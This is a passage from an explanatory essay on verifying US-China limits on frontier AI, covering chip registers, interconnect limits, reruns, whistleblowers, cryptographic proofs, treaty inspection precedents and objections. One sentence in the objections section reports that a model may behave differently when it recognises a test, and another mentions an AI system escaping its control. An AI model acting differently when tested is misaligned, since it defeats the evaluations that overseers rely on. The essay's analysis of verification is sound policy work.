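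Power meters help check the total, because chips use more electricity when they work harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing if a government wants to disguise it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes measuring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could compare these measurements with the register, but the paper does not cover undeclared data centres.

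Inspectors could instead make the forbidden work impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot only sends out text. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code. The limit would become less useful as developers learned to train models over slower connections.

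Inspectors can test the register by repeating some of the declared work. The country first hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of its records that reveals nothing about them but stops matching if anyone changes them. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, inspectors who rerun 60 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If 1 per cent are false, they need to rerun about 300 for the same chance.

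A mismatch in a rerun has been hard to interpret because AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the same program can give slightly different results on different machines. A cheat could blame any discrepancy on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact output of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100, so that a rerun either passes or fails. That result applies to models in use, and enforcing a rule about training would need an equivalent method for training. The inspectors also need a place for the reruns where neither government fears theft or tampering, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

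Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can uncover an undeclared data centre. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a secret project with 200 staff has about an 87 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 20 staff has about an 18 per cent chance. The real chances may be much lower, because a government would choose its most loyal people. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be private and narrow in scope, which would limit how many unrelated secrets an informant passes on.

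Verifying a ban on research depends even more on people, because research leaves little physical evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. One method is for national leaders to declare publicly that forbidden research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 order in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

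Researchers disagree about how much governments could verify today. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are verifiable even if governments need them very soon, although most of the methods they review require years of research. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, which would let inspectors walk through data centres and make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and look for methods those agencies could accept.

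Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They group the methods as oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and note that some are more mature than others. They expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with officials and companies.

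### Daley's feedback loop

Suppose American monitors want to confirm that a Chinese laboratory's training run stayed below the agreed threshold. They might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly China can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Given Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, we would expect China to restrict the data.

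Daley argues that the problem then reinforces itself. With less data, American analysts are less sure that China is complying. American opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes China more worried about spying. The same cycle occurs when China inspects the United States.

With better AI, monitoring can expose more secrets. A program that detects a hidden training run from electricity data and satellite images can also infer a laboratory's schedule from them. A government has to consider what its rival can learn from the data now and what better programs may extract from stored copies in ten years. Daley concludes that better monitoring can make agreement less likely.

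Daley supports this with the history of arms control but does not measure how strongly each step leads to the next, which determines whether the demands level off. If each refusal provokes a new demand half as large as the last, the total approaches twice the original demand (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but if each new demand is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing. Better monitoring can also reduce the demands, as it did for the United States in the test-ban talks.

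### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography might stop the loop at its first step. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In principle, a laboratory could prove that a run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP while keeping its code, data and model private.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of existing systems. The first proves that a particular model produced a particular output. The second proves that a laboratory carried out each step of training on the data it had committed to. The third certifies only some property of the training, such as that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. It requires less computation, and the amount does not grow with the number of training steps. Proofs that cover every step require a lot of computation, so they would be hardest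 to use on large training runs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a mathematical limit on quick proofs for computations that consult an outside component, which holds even without a privacy requirement.

Secure hardware is a more practical option. With "confidential computing", a protected part of a chip runs a program on private data and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on data they kept hidden from one another. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today.

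He does not think confidential computing is good enough for state secrets, because companies designed it for commercial customers and the United States or China might be able to break into it. He suggests a highly secure data centre that both countries oversee. A laboratory would do its work at home and hand over cryptographic commitments. It would later bring the data to the shared centre, where the commitments would show whether the data were genuine and approved programs would check them against the rules. The inspecting country could also keep its tests secret, so that the laboratory could not train a model just to pass them.

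The idea has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes from Tsinghua University in Beijing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data. Dong suspects that American safety standards also serve as industrial policy, and wants scientists from several countries to design the checks together.

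Few estimates exist of how much information an inspection reveals. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes placing an AI auditor inside secure hardware to answer an inspector's questions about private code. It calculates that limiting the number of questions can keep leakage to about 80 bits per session, as much information as 80 yes-or-no answers. This is a theoretical bound, not the result of a test between rival governments. Extracting one gigabyte at that rate would take 100 million sessions, so nobody could steal a large model this way. The limit protects short secrets much less well, because the answer to "does this site do military work?" takes up just one bit.

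Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He considers the method useful, but the research does not show that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state. He wants any such system to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions and combine the answers with other data.

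Good cryptography would therefore weaken the loop for declared work. It would not help find a hidden data centre, because nobody there would supply a proof. Governments would also need to trust the hardware, and China would have particular reason to worry about American-designed chips. They would still have to make a political decision about how much doubt to accept.

### Who inspects and who decides

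Two governments can inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did, or leave inspection to an international agency. A mixed body might collect the evidence jointly and let each government judge it. In Daley's plan, which takes this mixed approach, a secretariat run by both countries would receive limited records, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what should follow.

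Several groups looked for guidance in past treaties at an event held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. About 60 specialists and students spent two days with the centre's database, which records 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted who carries out each mechanism. Their figures and percentages imply these totals:

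| | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among several parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 | 20 |
| An international body inspects | 3 | 18 |

International bodies run about 5 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party agreements and 47 per cent in larger ones. Challenge inspections make up 9 of the 21 mechanisms run by international bodies, compared with 4 of the 78 in which the parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when one country accuses another. For AI, they recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories under two-country agreements while preparing for an international inspectorate.

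In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on the same 99 mechanisms and find that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. They propose a new inspectorate modelled on the agency for chemical weapons, with a permanent network that monitors electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful friend.

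The database records what governments wrote down, which may differ greatly from what inspectors did. For example, it includes the right to challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no member has ever used it. A treaty with many clauses is also counted many times, so a few detailed agreements can dominate the percentages. The number of treaties is itself uncertain, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 and the other two groups give 31. An association between the number of parties and the type of inspector also cannot show which type works better.

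Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how thorough verification is in 31 agreements by scoring each from 0 to 100 on six features. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to automatic inspections and how many stages of a weapon's life the treaty covers. The first START treaty scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics, and expect AI agreements to rely more on reports and triggered checks than on deep access.

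Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, although readers can change them in an online tool. With the original weights, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scores 18.8, while the Antarctic Treaty, which lets any party inspect anything, scores 17.4. This ranking is a doubtful guide to how much a treaty restricts. The score also does not measure politics, so readers cannot use it to test whether politics explains the exceptions.

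An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably begin with direct inspection or a joint secretariat, because two countries do not need a large agency. Splitting the votes evenly would repeat the deadlock that paralysed inspectors in Korea. Triggering inspections automatically would avoid this, but false alarms would add to the inspectors' work. If a network took one reading a day at each of 1,000 data centres and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 readings, it would trigger about 365 unnecessary inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, with decades of experience, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

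### Questions for the drafters of an AI clause

The failures in earlier agreements suggest what to settle before signing an AI agreement, and Iraq and North Korea make undeclared sites an obvious place to start. Scher and colleagues would track chips from the factory and use intelligence to find the rest, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues would look for anomalies in electricity and trade data. Daley would compare records with chip inventories, but he does not say whether inspectors could enter an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI chips, leaves out ordinary consumer chips and does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so it offers drafters no guidance on getting inspectors into a site that refuses them entry.

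The nuclear safeguards system has a military exemption that lets a state withdraw submarine fuel from inspection, and a similar exemption for AI could cover a country's most capable systems. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to apply even to very sensitive uses, and try to design checks that protect military secrets without exempting military computers. They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, rating verification there as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. Daley acknowledges that a single cluster may serve both commercial and military users, but does not say how an agreement should treat such a cluster.

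*Notice and deadlines* need to be far shorter than in older treaties. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at half speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours. That allows two such runs in the five days that a host can have before a chemical weapons challenge inspection, and ten in the 24 days that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran. Daley calls for a "rapid challenge process" but doesn't specify how many hours it should take. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the details of access for later work.

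Drafters also have to decide what happens if a country refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty could define refusal as a violation, and that others could presume it hides a more serious one. This would give inspectors some leverage over a country that turns them away, though the same presumption did not get inspectors into North Korea's suspected sites in 1993. Daley suggests penalties that increase in stages, from closer inspection to a loss of market access, but does not say whether a refusal would trigger them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not discuss refusal.

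The annotated draft treaty of 2025 has a "green light" rule for challenge inspections, under which an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, so members who stay neutral help the accused. With automatic triggers, inspections would go ahead by default, and members could still block a frivolous one with a "red light" vote. Daley's secretariat would be "jointly governed", which leaves open what happens when its two governors disagree.

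The last question is whether a finding will come before someone has finished and copied the model, and it has no close parallel in the older cases. Inspectors can still count and destroy a missile found after its deployment. But a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in less than three minutes. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only afterwards "provides information, not a warning", so he wants monitoring during training. Reruns, interviews and most inspections would usually come too late to stop a short run, although the risk of exposure might still deter one.

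Placing inspectors inside the laboratory could give earlier warning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators should have the same access as employees while a company trains a model. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that such evaluators solve the problem within a company but not between rival states. She suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow down when they appear. That would leave more time to resolve a disputed finding, provided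 that each government can see the warning signs in the other's laboratories.

### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is too weak to be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the radiation detectors that INF inspectors used to tell an SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. No instrument can show as conclusively that an AI model is dangerous. Dong adds that developers update models quickly and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Chemical weapons inspectors have used largely the same rules since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. They also doubt that an agency paying $80,000 to $130,000 a year could hire engineers who may earn $500,000 or more in industry.

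Daley replies that he borrows arms control's methods, not its strategy, and that a locked door or a tied vote hinders an inspector in the same way whether the building contains centrifuges or chips. This is a good answer for rules about compute, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but a poor one for rules about what a model can do.

Another objection is that the leading country has little reason to accept checks. Donald Trump says the United States leads China and the leader in AI "wins". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the power that AI could give a state. Daley largely concedes the point. If a short lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the leader gives up something valuable by revealing its plans, and verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. But a government may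 misjudge how long its lead will last. The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted only a few years. Wagman also argues that neither country gains from a system that escapes its control, which gives even a leader a reason to want limits on its rival.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a third difficulty when he said of a possible deal with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues take a similar view of rules on data centres today, but they expect this to change within a few years if governments invest in verification. Daley warns that some demands for certainty will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", much as in the test-ban debates.

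Wagman's answer is to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance is the better choice. If monitors have a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing a hidden project, they have an 88 per cent chance of noticing it within six months, which might be enough to deter a government that fears those consequences. If the project takes only one month, the chance is 30 per cent, and the sceptics' complaint is much more reasonable.

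Daley proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Independent teams would then test the system against those figures and publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty, without explaining how to evade the system. Opponents could still reject the result, but they would have to argue against a standard their own government had accepted.
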